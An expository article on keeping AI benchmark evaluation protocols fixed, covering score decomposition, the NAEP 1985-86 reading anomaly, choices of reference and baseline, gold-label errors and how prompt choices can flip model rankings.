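# Fixed evaluation protocols for repeated model selection

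## Why a change in score can have two causes

An evaluation protocol is everything besides the model that determines an AI model's score on a test: the test items, the reference that outputs are scored against (such as a gold answer, a set of labels, or another model's outputs), the prompts, the conditions under which the model runs, the scorer, and the rules for aggregating and reporting results. Developers of language models run such tests constantly. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive stages, and developers score them to decide which one to keep. Before a release, they score the finished model again to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Outside evaluators run similar tests on models from many developers. Here, a candidate is any model or checkpoint that a team is considering for selection or release.

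The decision usually rests on a difference between scores, such as 74 for this candidate and 70 for the last one. The 4 points may come from a difference between the models or from a change in the protocol. Between the two runs, someone may have corrected a few gold answers, reworded the instructions, allowed longer outputs or updated the scoring software, and any of these can change a score even if the model stays the same. Drift is a change in any protocol component, announced or not, between two scores that are then compared.

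### The parts of a protocol

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a model's score on a benchmark as a set of nested functions. For a model m,

S(m) = A( E( I( m, P(D) ) ) )

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of items and their references. P is the prompt specification, which turns each item into the model's input text, including instructions, worked examples, chat formatting, and answer format requirements. I is inference, which runs the model on those prompts with its decoding settings (how the software picks each next piece of text), output length limit, and stop sequences (strings that end the output as soon as they appear). E extracts an answer from the output and scores it. A aggregates the item scores into one number.

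A model's score can change even when its knowledge of the subject does not. Suppose the gold answer to a multiple-choice question is C and the prompt specifies a single-letter answer, but the model writes two sentences of reasoning and ends with "so the answer is C". The item scores 1 if the extraction rule takes the last standalone capital letter, and 0 if it takes only the first character of the output. If the output instead hits the length limit before an answer letter appears, the aggregation policy can count the item as wrong or drop it from the denominator, and dropping it gives a higher average.

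The model appears in the formula only once, as an input to I, and everything else is protocol. Berriche and colleagues divide the four stages after the dataset into nine settings that a team can write down and hold constant: the prompt template and chat formatting; the decoding settings, maximum output length and stop sequences; the extraction rule, scoring rule and policy on denominators; and the aggregation rule. Reporting rules are also needed, because a team that computes three metrics still has to choose which one goes in the table.

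Because of the order of the nesting, a change to E or A leaves the model's outputs as they were, so a team that stored them can re-score them and learn the exact effect of the change on those outputs. After a change to P or I, the team has to run the model again to get new outputs. Gold answers belong to the dataset, but they normally don't enter the prompt, so correcting one requires only re-scoring.

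### Splitting one difference into two

Suppose the old model scored 70 under the old protocol and the new model scored 74 under the new one. Two things changed and there is only one subtraction, so nobody can say how much of the 4 points belongs to the model. The remedy is to re-run the old model under the new protocol, which evaluators call a backfill. Say it gives 73. Then

74 − 70 = (74 − 73) + (73 − 70) = 1 + 3

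The first bracket compares two models under one protocol, and the second compares two protocols on one model. The new model is better by 1 point, and the other 3 points come from the change in protocol.

There is another way to do it. The team could have run the new model under the old protocol instead. Say that gives 72.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 73 |
| New model | 72 | 74 |

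Now the same 4 points split differently:

74 − 70 = (72 − 70) + (74 − 72) = 2 + 2

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because model and protocol interact: the new protocol raises the old model's score by 3 points and the new model's by only 2. This could easily happen if, for instance, the new protocol allows longer outputs. An old model that often reached the length limit before giving its answer would gain more from the extra length than a new model that writes shorter outputs. When this happens, a team can't remove the protocol's effect by subtracting the same number from every score.

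The interaction is 74 − 73 − 72 + 70 = −1. The 4-point change is therefore the sum of three terms: 2 for the model, measured under the old protocol; 3 for the protocol, measured on the old model; and −1 for the interaction. When the interaction is zero, both orders of subtraction give the same effects for the model and the protocol.

Educational statisticians have used this three-part split for decades. In *Partitioning NAEP Trend Data*, Beaton and Chromy (2007) applied it to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a recurring federal test of American schoolchildren, to separate changes in how well students read from changes in who the students were. Between 1975 and 2004, the average reading score of 13-year-olds rose by 3.0 points. White students gained 3.9 points, Black students 18.6, Hispanic students 9.9 and all others 9.2. Every group gained more than the overall average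 did because White students, who had the highest average, fell from 80.9 to 64 percent of the total. The split gives 6.1 points for proficiency, −4.3 for the change in population and 1.2 for the joint effect.

The same algebra applies when a protocol change alters the mix of questions, which is common. A model's accuracy on each category of question replaces the group averages, and each category's share of the test replaces the population shares. If the share of hard questions grows, the average score can stay flat or fall even while models improve in every category.

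Which split a team should use depends on what it wants to know. If it trusts the new protocol and has to choose between the two models, the 1-point difference is the relevant one. If it wants to know what the old chart would have shown had the test not changed, the relevant difference is 2 points. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 points for the model and 2.5 for the protocol, but 1.5 is not the difference between the models under either protocol. The scores in all four cells also carry sampling error, and with effects this small, that error may be larger than the change the team is trying to split.

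Interactions between model and protocol are common enough to matter. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that nine of ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark once the settings were standardized. If standardizing the settings had changed every model's score by the same number of points, the rankings would have stayed the same.

### Choosing among candidates and following a trend

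A fixed protocol serves two purposes, and they ask for different kinds of sameness.

A team that ranks five checkpoints this afternoon needs to score all five with the same protocol. If a clumsy prompt lowers every checkpoint's score by 4 points, the loss cancels when the team compares them. The team can rewrite the whole protocol next month without affecting today's choice, as long as it scores every candidate in the next round with the new protocol. Interactions between the protocol and individual checkpoints do not cancel. A template that lowers only one checkpoint's score will distort the ranking, even if the team applies it identically to all five.

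Tracking a trend requires a more stable protocol than ranking models tested on the same afternoon. A chart of scores over two years compares runs made far apart, so its points are comparable only to the extent that the protocol stayed the same between them. If a protocol change shifts every model's score by 4 points, the order of models tested together doesn't change, but the shift looks like progress or decline on the chart.

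Some decisions that look like selection are trend comparisons. Whether a model is better than the last one is a selection question if the team runs both models now, and a trend question if it takes the last model's score from the archive. A release threshold is a subtler case because only one model seems to be involved, but the threshold itself comes from an earlier round. Suppose a developer using the old protocol decided to release only models that score at least 73 on a safety test. The old model in the table scored 70 and failed. Under the new protocol, the same model scores 73 and passes. The new model also passes, with 74, but would have failed with 72 under the old protocol. When the protocol changes, somebody has to reset the threshold or measure how far the scale has moved.

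### The 1985-86 reading anomaly

NAEP's reading results from the 1980s show how hard it is to separate the two causes after the fact. The assessment had tracked reading among 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds since 1971. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran it under federal contract, introduced a new design in 1984 and made further changes for 1986. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that between 1984 and 1986, scores fell sharply for 17-year-olds, fell less for 9-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds.

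Officials did not believe that the drop in scores reflected a real decline in reading. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), published in *Education Week*, NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, explained that a real decline of that size would have been obvious to everyone. The 13-year-olds' results looked normal, as did scores in other subjects. Test publishers and state officials told NAEP they had seen nothing similar on their own tests. NAEP staff looked into the statistical procedures, the sampling, the types of question, and even whether testing on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded had affected the results. Lapointe called all of these "blind alleys".

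ETS's own technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes ETS had made to the assessment, singly or in combination, as the possible cause, but the existing data were not enough to estimate their effect.

The 1986 NAEP differed from the 1984 one in many ways. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (1985), an ETS memorandum, had set out plans for a new definition of age eligibility, one testing period in the spring instead of three spread over the school year, and an assessment covering four subjects. A 15-member panel appointed by the Education Department and chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford found that the 1986 test came 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and asked students more background questions. Questions carried over from 1984 also appeared in different places in the booklets,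 next to different questions. In his 2016 history, Haertel writes that investigators attributed much of the problem with the 1986 results to these changes in position and context, though the reasons "may never be fully understood".

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports two more points from the panel. First, the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weak readers most, which would be an interaction of the kind in the table above. Second, the panel thought the 1984 scores might have been too high. School reforms in 1983 may have pushed more students to drop out for a time, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who stayed. One panel member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented. She argued that the fall was real and reflected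 changes in teaching, including a move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

NAEP could not settle this argument with the data it had, which covered the 1984 students on the 1984 test and the 1986 students on the 1986 test. These are the two diagonal cells of the table, and NAEP had no usable figure for either of the others. An AI developer in this position can often run the old model on the new test, but NAEP could not retest the 1984 students as 9-year-olds. Instead, in 1988 it gave both versions of the test to samples of students, a design known as a bridge study. The difference between those samples' scores estimates the effect of the test change on the 1988 students. Applying that estimate to 1986 requires assuming that the change affected students in both years equally.

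Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the results in a report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large falls probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. So Chall was right that there had been some decline, but it was small, and a recovery within two years is hard to reconcile with a lasting change in how schools taught reading. The 13-year-olds' apparent gain had become a slight loss, so the change of test had hidden the direction of their trend as well as its size. Even then, the report by Zwick and colleagues described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again declined to publish the 1986 scores.

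The report also contained the sentence "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits to Albert Beaton and calls a guiding rule for NAEP. Taken literally, the rule is stricter than this case requires, since the 1988 experiment recovered a usable trend across a changed test by measuring the effect of the change. But the result came four years after the test and needed a special round of data collection. ETS's next contract required extensive field testing before any change of design.

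NAEP now separates the two purposes by running two assessments. It updates the main assessment as curricula and testing methods change, and keeps the content and procedures of the long-term trend assessment as stable as possible. Accounts differ on how far the anomaly caused this split. Haertel traces the parallel data collections to the 1984 redesign, while Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, says the programmes separated after 1986 because of that year's problems. Haertel notes that the two trend lines do not quite match in the years they both cover.

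Even when the questions stay the same, a change in score may not reflect a change in students' ability. Kolen repeats an example from Rebecca Zwick, the lead author of the 1990 report, about a science question on acid rain that NAEP used in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over the decade, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science.

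## Building and fixing the reference

AI benchmarks use four main kinds of reference, and a team that wants to repeat a measurement has to keep more than the obvious part of each.

| Reference | What to save and hold constant |
|---|---|
| Gold answers | The answers, any accepted variants, and the rule that decides whether an output matches |
| Human labels | Each annotator's labels, the guidelines, and the rule that turns disagreement into one label |
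| A baseline model | The baseline's actual outputs on every item |
| A group of models | The list of members and each member's scores |

### Gold answers and the matching rule

Freezing the reference means freezing the scoring code as well as the file of gold answers. For example, if the gold answer to a question is "1,200" and a model writes "1200", the item scores 1 if the code removes commas and 0 if it doesn't.

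*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) gives examples from a benchmark that tests how well systems find personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. Each label is a span with a start position, an end position and a type. Under the strict rule, two spans match only if all three are equal. A relaxed rule ignores the type. Two sets of human labels for the same texts agreed at 79.6 points under the strict rule and 82.2 under the relaxed one.

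Two other problems were harder to see. The benchmark reported a separate score for partial matches, but its original code looked for predicted spans by exact string search, so partial matches almost never occurred. The partial and exact scores were identical in all 24 blocks of results. The pipeline also merged 25 types of personal information into 17 before release, which put national identity numbers and tax identifiers into one class. Annotators had often confused two of the merged types, and after the merge that confusion no longer counted as disagreement. If a later version separated the types again, scores would probably fall for every model.

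### Human labels and the rule for disagreement

When several people label the same item, a benchmark's builders need a rule for combining their labels. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that three raters judged each response in the data used to train its automatic evaluator, and the majority decided. When only two raters label an item and they disagree, there is no majority, so the builders need a different rule. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured how much one such rule affected scores.

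Their benchmark has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Nearly every prompt has two independent sets of labels, Annotator A and Annotator B. A third pass was supposed to settle disagreements, but it skipped some of them. In those cases, an undocumented default kept A's labels 98.7 percent of the time. It supplied the gold labels for 10.6 percent of all prompts and 16.5 percent of the Arabic ones. Where the third pass covered a disagreement, the gold labels matched B slightly more often than A (42.3 percent against 38.5), so the overall tilt towards A came from the default.

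Experts had also relabelled a sample of the prompts from scratch. This left 2,628 prompts with two usable references: the pipeline's gold labels and the experts' labels. The gold labels matched A's labels exactly on 83.4 percent of these prompts and B's on 76.1 percent. The experts' labels matched A's and B's equally often, on 70.5 percent each.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored A's and B's labels against each reference, as if they were the outputs of two systems. They used F1, which for spans is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of spans in the output and the reference, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

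| | Delivered gold | Experts' labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A minus B | +2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

A leads by 2.83 points when scored against the delivered gold but trails by 0.12, effectively a tie, when scored against the experts' labels. This 2.95-point change in the margin (95 percent confidence interval 1.97 to 3.87) is an interaction between reference and system.

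Most of the disagreement was about where a span begins and ends. When A and B chose the same boundaries, they also chose the same type at least 95.6 percent of the time in every language. They differed, for example, on whether a title is part of a name and whether a country code is part of a phone number. Neither answer is wrong, but exact matching credits only the answer that follows the reference's convention.

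In Hindi, A leads B by 3.97 points under the delivered gold but trails by 1.30 under the experts' labels. This 5.27-point swing has an interval of 2.64 to 8.05, so the choice of reference changed the comparison. The data do not show that B is better, because the interval around the −1.30 difference runs from −4.39 to +1.55 and includes zero. In Swedish, A's score hardly changed. The experts' labels there also matched A more often than B, by 5.3 percentage points, so switching references could not reveal much.

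The scored outputs were human annotation passes, not AI model outputs. This matters for the size of the effect because the delivered gold was partly copied from A's labels, and an AI model's output would not normally enter the gold this way. A model trained on A's labels could still benefit from the gold's bias toward them. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the effect of copying by keeping only prompts where the gold matched neither A nor B. The interaction fell to 0.10, but only 135 prompts remained and the interval ran from −2.81 to +2.94, so the check was inconclusive.

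They suggest that benchmarks publish a reference-sensitivity band, which is how much scores moved when only the reference changed. Theirs is 6.3 points, the upper end of the confidence interval for A's change. The same calculation for B gives 3.4. They say the band describes this benchmark and warn against using it as a significance threshold.

The band shows how far one score can move, which matters most when a trend chart crosses a change of reference. A team choosing between two candidates scored against the same reference should look at the interaction instead. The interaction here is 2.95 points, still as large as A's apparent lead.

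Computing both figures requires no new labelling if the individual labels still exist. Most benchmark builders publish only the combined gold labels, so outsiders can't run the check. A builder can also check whether the gold labels favour one annotator by counting how often they exactly match each annotator's.

### One model as the baseline

Open-ended tasks such as writing an email have no gold answer, so many benchmarks use a judge, usually another language model, to compare the candidate's answer to each prompt with the answer from a fixed baseline model. The candidate's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer.

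A win rate depends on the baseline as much as on the candidate. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge rates answers to four prompts from 1 to 10 and prefers whichever is higher:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Candidate Y | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak baseline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

X wins 100 percent of the time against the weak baseline and never against the strong one, while Y wins 50 percent of the time against both. Changing the baseline therefore reverses their ranking, even though their outputs stay the same. In a direct comparison, X and Y would tie with two wins each.

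*AlpacaEval*, a widely used benchmark of 805 instructions, compared models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in version 1. In January 2024, version 2.0 replaced that baseline with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, to make the test harder and closer to the state of the art. *Self-Judge* (2024) lists scores for the same models on both versions. GPT-4 (the June 2023 release) fell from 93.78 to 15.76, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 93.42 to 14.13. AlpacaEval changed its judge and the judge's prompt in the same update, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of the fall the new baseline caused.

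Neither version separated the two models well. They scored 0.36 points apart near the top of the scale with one version and 1.63 points apart near the bottom with the other. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) similarly left its AlpacaEval 2.0 results out of the main text because the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close to distinguish the models under study.

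A team has to save the baseline's outputs as well as its name, because the outputs are the reference. AlpacaEval grew out of an earlier benchmark, AlpacaFarm, which limited answers to 300 tokens (word fragments). AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 and generated new answers from text-davinci-003. The baseline kept its name, but according to AlpacaEval's documentation, the two sets of results are not comparable, even on items whose prompts stayed the same.

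*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of baseline, called the "anchor" in the paper, matters when nothing else changes. Five judge models each compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard v2.0, making about 866,000 comparisons in all. The team then ranked the models using each of the 22 in turn as the only baseline, and measured how well each ranking agreed with one based on human votes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Depending on the judge, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines. It differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, so choosing a baseline deserves at least as much care as choosing a judge.

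The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst baseline. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose doesn't help rank them. Very weak models had the opposite problem, and models from the middle of the ranking worked best.

An inconsistent judge makes matters worse. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the ranking depends on which of them serves as the baseline. Its authors recommend comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each model a strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at

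P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Comparing every pair of models removes the need for a single baseline, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 22 models, there are 231 pairs, compared with 21 if one of the models is the baseline.

A good argument against freezing a baseline for years is that as models improve, a baseline that started in the middle of the field becomes weak, and more and more candidates beat it on nearly every prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline "cannot be static" and must change with the models being compared.

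This is right for selection, and it takes little effort because a team can change the baseline between rounds. There is often a natural choice, such as the model that the new one would replace. With only two or three candidates, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing them directly. A trend chart requires keeping the old baseline for longer, and when that baseline stops separating models, the team has to judge the older models' saved outputs against a new baseline. AlpacaEval offers a substitute that takes less work, a regression model that predicts win rates against other baselines, but its predictions are weaker evidence than actual comparisons.

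### A group of models as the reference

Some scores compare a model with a whole group of models. The best-known example comes from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that went into maintenance mode in June 2026 (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*). HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) points out that this is a form of Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank.

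Under this method, a model's score can change because other models joined the table. Take four models with these accuracies:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | 78 | 60 | 55 |
| Task 2 | 71 | 70 | 50 | 52 |
| Task 3 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 58 |

If only A and B are in the pool, A wins two of the three tasks, so its mean win rate is 67 percent and B's is 33 percent. When C and D are added, A beats all of the other three on each of the first two tasks and none on the last, so it stays at 67 percent. B beats two of the other three on each of the first two tasks and all of them on the last, so its mean win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 78 percent. B now ranks above A, although the accuracies of both are unchanged.

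Ranks also leave out the size of each win. In the example, A wins twice, by 2 points and 1 point, while B wins once, by 25. *InstructEval* (2023) criticizes HELM's method for hiding these margins. The plain average is 63.7 for A and 71.0 for B, regardless of which other models are in the pool.

HELM used ranks because its tasks had different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales makes little sense. In 2025, a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), it switched because the older method, mean win rate, depends on the pool of models and reacts to small variations in task scores. But in both benchmark suites that the paper studied, mean win rate was typically the hardest rule to manipulate. A developer can raise a plain average with large gains on a few tasks, but has to overtake rivals on many tasks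 to raise a mean win rate.

A team can keep that advantage and remove the pool dependence by freezing the pool. It chooses, say, ten models, saves their scores, and compares each candidate with those ten only, so a new candidate cannot change another candidate's score. The frozen pool will become outdated, as a single baseline does, though a pool with a wide range of ability should stay useful for longer.

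*AILuminate* uses a group of models differently, to turn a safety score into a grade. It divides the percentage of a model's responses that violate the benchmark's safety rules by the percentage for a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". The reference system consists of the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and the higher of their two percentages is used.

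Suppose those two models violate the rules in 1 and 2 percent of responses. The reference is 2 percent, so a candidate that also scores 2 percent has a ratio of 1 and is rated "Good". Later, somebody releases a small open model that scores 0.8 percent. The best two models now score 0.8 and 1 percent, so the reference drops to 1 percent. The same candidate now has a ratio of 2 and is rated "Fair".

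MLCommons wants this to happen and expects the reference to improve over time, raising the standard for everyone. That aim is reasonable for a buyer who wants to compare a product with what is available today. But the grade can mislead a developer who wants to know whether its own models are becoming safer, and the violation rate is the better number to track for that purpose.

Dividing by a reference also cancels part of the evaluator's error. AILuminate's automatic evaluator tends to flag safe responses as violations, which inflates both the candidate's rate and the reference's rate. The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't get this benefit because it requires an absolute rate of 0.1 percent or less. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, even a perfectly safe model would miss that grade.

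### When the gold answers are wrong

Every large benchmark contains some wrong gold answers. A team that leaves in the errors it finds will reward models for wrong answers, but correcting them means new scores can't be compared directly with old ones.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. In one faulty item, the preferred answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some errors came from mechanical rules for building items, such as counting a response as correct because it has the required format. Others were copied from older datasets into new benchmarks without checking. Still other items had no single best answer.

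Their method uses the answers of 114 models. It starts from a standard formula in educational testing for the probability that model m gives the gold answer to item i:

P = c_i + (d_i − c_i) · σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The parameter c is roughly the chance of matching the gold answer by guessing, and d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and compare the fits. If d = 0 fits better, models become less likely to give the gold answer as they get stronger, which suggests that the gold answer is wrong.

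The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3 percent of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding unclear ones, 95 percent were mislabelled. These figures rely on GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models, so errors that all strong models share could go undetected. The method also needs many models. With only seven, precision among the top 100 items fell from 98 to 71 percent.

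Land and Bikel call the flagged items "a review queue and not a relabeling". Strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer, which looks the same as a wrong gold label if you see only the models' answers, so a person has to decide. That person should also check whether the gold answer is an error or just a convention, like the country codes in the personal-information benchmark. Changing a convention replaces one defensible reference with another and makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, for little gain.

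For real errors, the best remedy is to keep both the original and the corrected reference and score every model's saved outputs against each. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 50 of them have wrong gold answers. The old model answers 850 of the other 950 items correctly. On the 50 bad items, it gives the true answer 30 times and happens to give the wrong gold answer 15 times. The new model answers 860 of the 950 correctly, and on the bad items it gives the true answer 45 times and the wrong gold answer 3 times.

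| | Original gold | Corrected gold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| New model | 86.3 | 90.5 |

The new model looks slightly worse than the old one with the original gold, but it is 2.5 points better with the corrected gold. A team that compared the new model's corrected score with the old model's archived score would report a gain of 4.0 points, of which 1.5 came from the correction.

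The correction helps the two models by different amounts, and this happens with real models too. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores answers by how good they are), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the flagged gold answers 78 percent of the time on preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed 38 percent of the time. Correcting those labels would therefore lower its score far more than theirs. The labels may have been in its training data.

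What a team can rescore depends on what it saved. Total scores are useless for this, and extracted answers are less useful than full outputs because a new gold answer may need a new matching rule. If the team rewrites an ambiguous question, the old outputs no longer apply and it has to rerun every model. It can avoid this by dropping the item, as long as it does so for all models, past and present. In pairwise tests, a new baseline answer requires new judgments, so the old judge must still be available. For coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which use tests instead of gold answers, the team needs the saved code and a working copy of the environment to run it in.

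The way a team finds errors can also bias the result. A developer that checks only the items its own model got wrong will find only corrections that help that model. Land and Bikel's method has a milder version of this problem, because it finds items where strong models reject the gold answer but misses items where they accept a wrong gold answer. Reviewers can reduce the bias by judging each item without seeing which model gave which answer, and by also checking a random sample of unflagged items. Although only 3% of the unflagged items are bad, there are about 18,000 of them, so they include roughly 550 bad items, compared with about 700 on the flagged list.

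## Choosing and fixing the prompts

With the items and references settled, a team has to fix the text that each model reads. The question is only one part of it. A prompt for a multiple-choice item can contain:

- the prompt template, which is the fixed text into which the software inserts each item
- a system message, which gives the model general instructions before the item
- worked examples, which are solved questions placed ahead of the real one
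- the answer options, in some order and with labels such as A to D
- an instruction on how to write the answer

Two teams can use the same benchmark and differ on all of these. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmarks, compares how four software libraries present the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Library | Instructions around the question | System message |
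|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, then adds "Let's think step by step" | None |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line that gives the letter | Depends on the model |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Gives the question first, then asks for a letter | None |
| Groq openbench | Asks for a last line that gives the letter, with no request to think | "You are a helpful assistant." |

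The simple-evals library sends a short system message to some OpenAI models, a long one to two Claude models and none to reasoning models, so two models in the same results table may have received different prompts. Epoch AI leaves the system message empty for every model in its own runs.

Evaluation prompts include worked examples partly because earlier models needed them. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, can't handle a question on its own. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that evaluators showed them three to eight or more solved examples to give them a pattern to continue. Five examples became standard for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A team that uses examples has to use the same ones in the same order every time.

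### When a shared prompt favours one model

Freezing the prompt removes one source of drift, so a model's successive scores become comparable. The prompt can still favor one model over another, because its effect cancels out of a comparison only if it is equal for both. Suppose that model A would average 70 and model B 72 over all the prompts an evaluator could reasonably have chosen, but the frozen prompt adds 3 points to A's score and takes 1 from B's. A then scores 73 and B scores 71, and rerunning the test with the same prompt will produce the same wrong ranking. Similarly, part of a new model's gain on a trend chart may come from suiting the frozen prompt better than its predecessor did.

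Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, give a formula for how often this reverses a ranking. Let d be the true difference, σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of the two models' scores across prompts, and ρ the correlation between their scores on the same prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the chance of seeing the wrong order is

Φ( −|d| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

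where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a true difference of 2 points and standard deviations of 3 points for both models. If ρ is 0.8, a randomly chosen prompt gives the wrong order 15 percent of the time. If ρ is 0, it does so 32 percent of the time. As ρ approaches 1, the chance falls to zero, because every prompt then moves both models by the same amount.

The case for a single shared prompt depends on the same prompts working well for different models, and often they don't. Li, Wu and colleagues varied the worked examples on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The correlations between models' scores were mostly low, and the one between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B was clearly negative. When they also varied the option labels and task descriptions on HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-7B placed anywhere from first to sixth among seven models.

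In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or stray quotation marks. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases, counting any swap, even between two nearly equal models. Some changes did much more than swap adjacent models. When prompts had no worked examples, padding them with quotation marks or newlines produced rankings that correlated with the original ones at only 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

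### How often the verdict flips

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often an evaluator's choices decide which of two models looks better. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks related to alignment. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

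The configurations for each benchmark combined four templates, three numbers of worked examples (0, 3 or 5), three sampling settings and two scoring methods. One scoring method extracts an answer from the model's free text. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, and works with only one sampling setting. This leaves 48 valid configurations for each of four benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, which allows only probability scoring. With three models, that makes 612 scores, or cells. Each benchmark used a fixed set of 292 to 295 questions throughout.

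Their flip rate for a pair of models is

min(N_A, N_B) / N

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of configurations in which A and B score higher, and N is the number of all configurations, including ties. If A wins in 36 of 48 configurations and B in 12, the flip rate is 12/48 = 0.25. A rate of 0 means that one of the models never wins, and 0.5 is an even split. Two labs that pick different configurations at random will disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. In this example, they disagree in 2 × 36 × 12 / (48 × 47) = 38 percent of cases.

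The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible rankings appeared.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest flip rate | Highest with free-text scoring only | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 0.361 | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 0.361 | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 0.361 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | – | 3 |

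On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority, a nearly even split. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared, although one appeared only with the most random sampling setting. Changes in scoring method explain some of the reversals on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but many remain when the scoring method stays the same.

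Changing only the prompt template can change which model ranks first. Li, Fan and Zhuang compared two templates on TruthfulQA with free-text scoring, no worked examples and no random sampling. Yi came first and Qwen last with the minimal template, which is the question followed by "Answer:". Qwen came first with a template that announces a multiple-choice question and asks for the single best answer. The result held on three random subsets of the questions, except that Qwen and Yi tied once.

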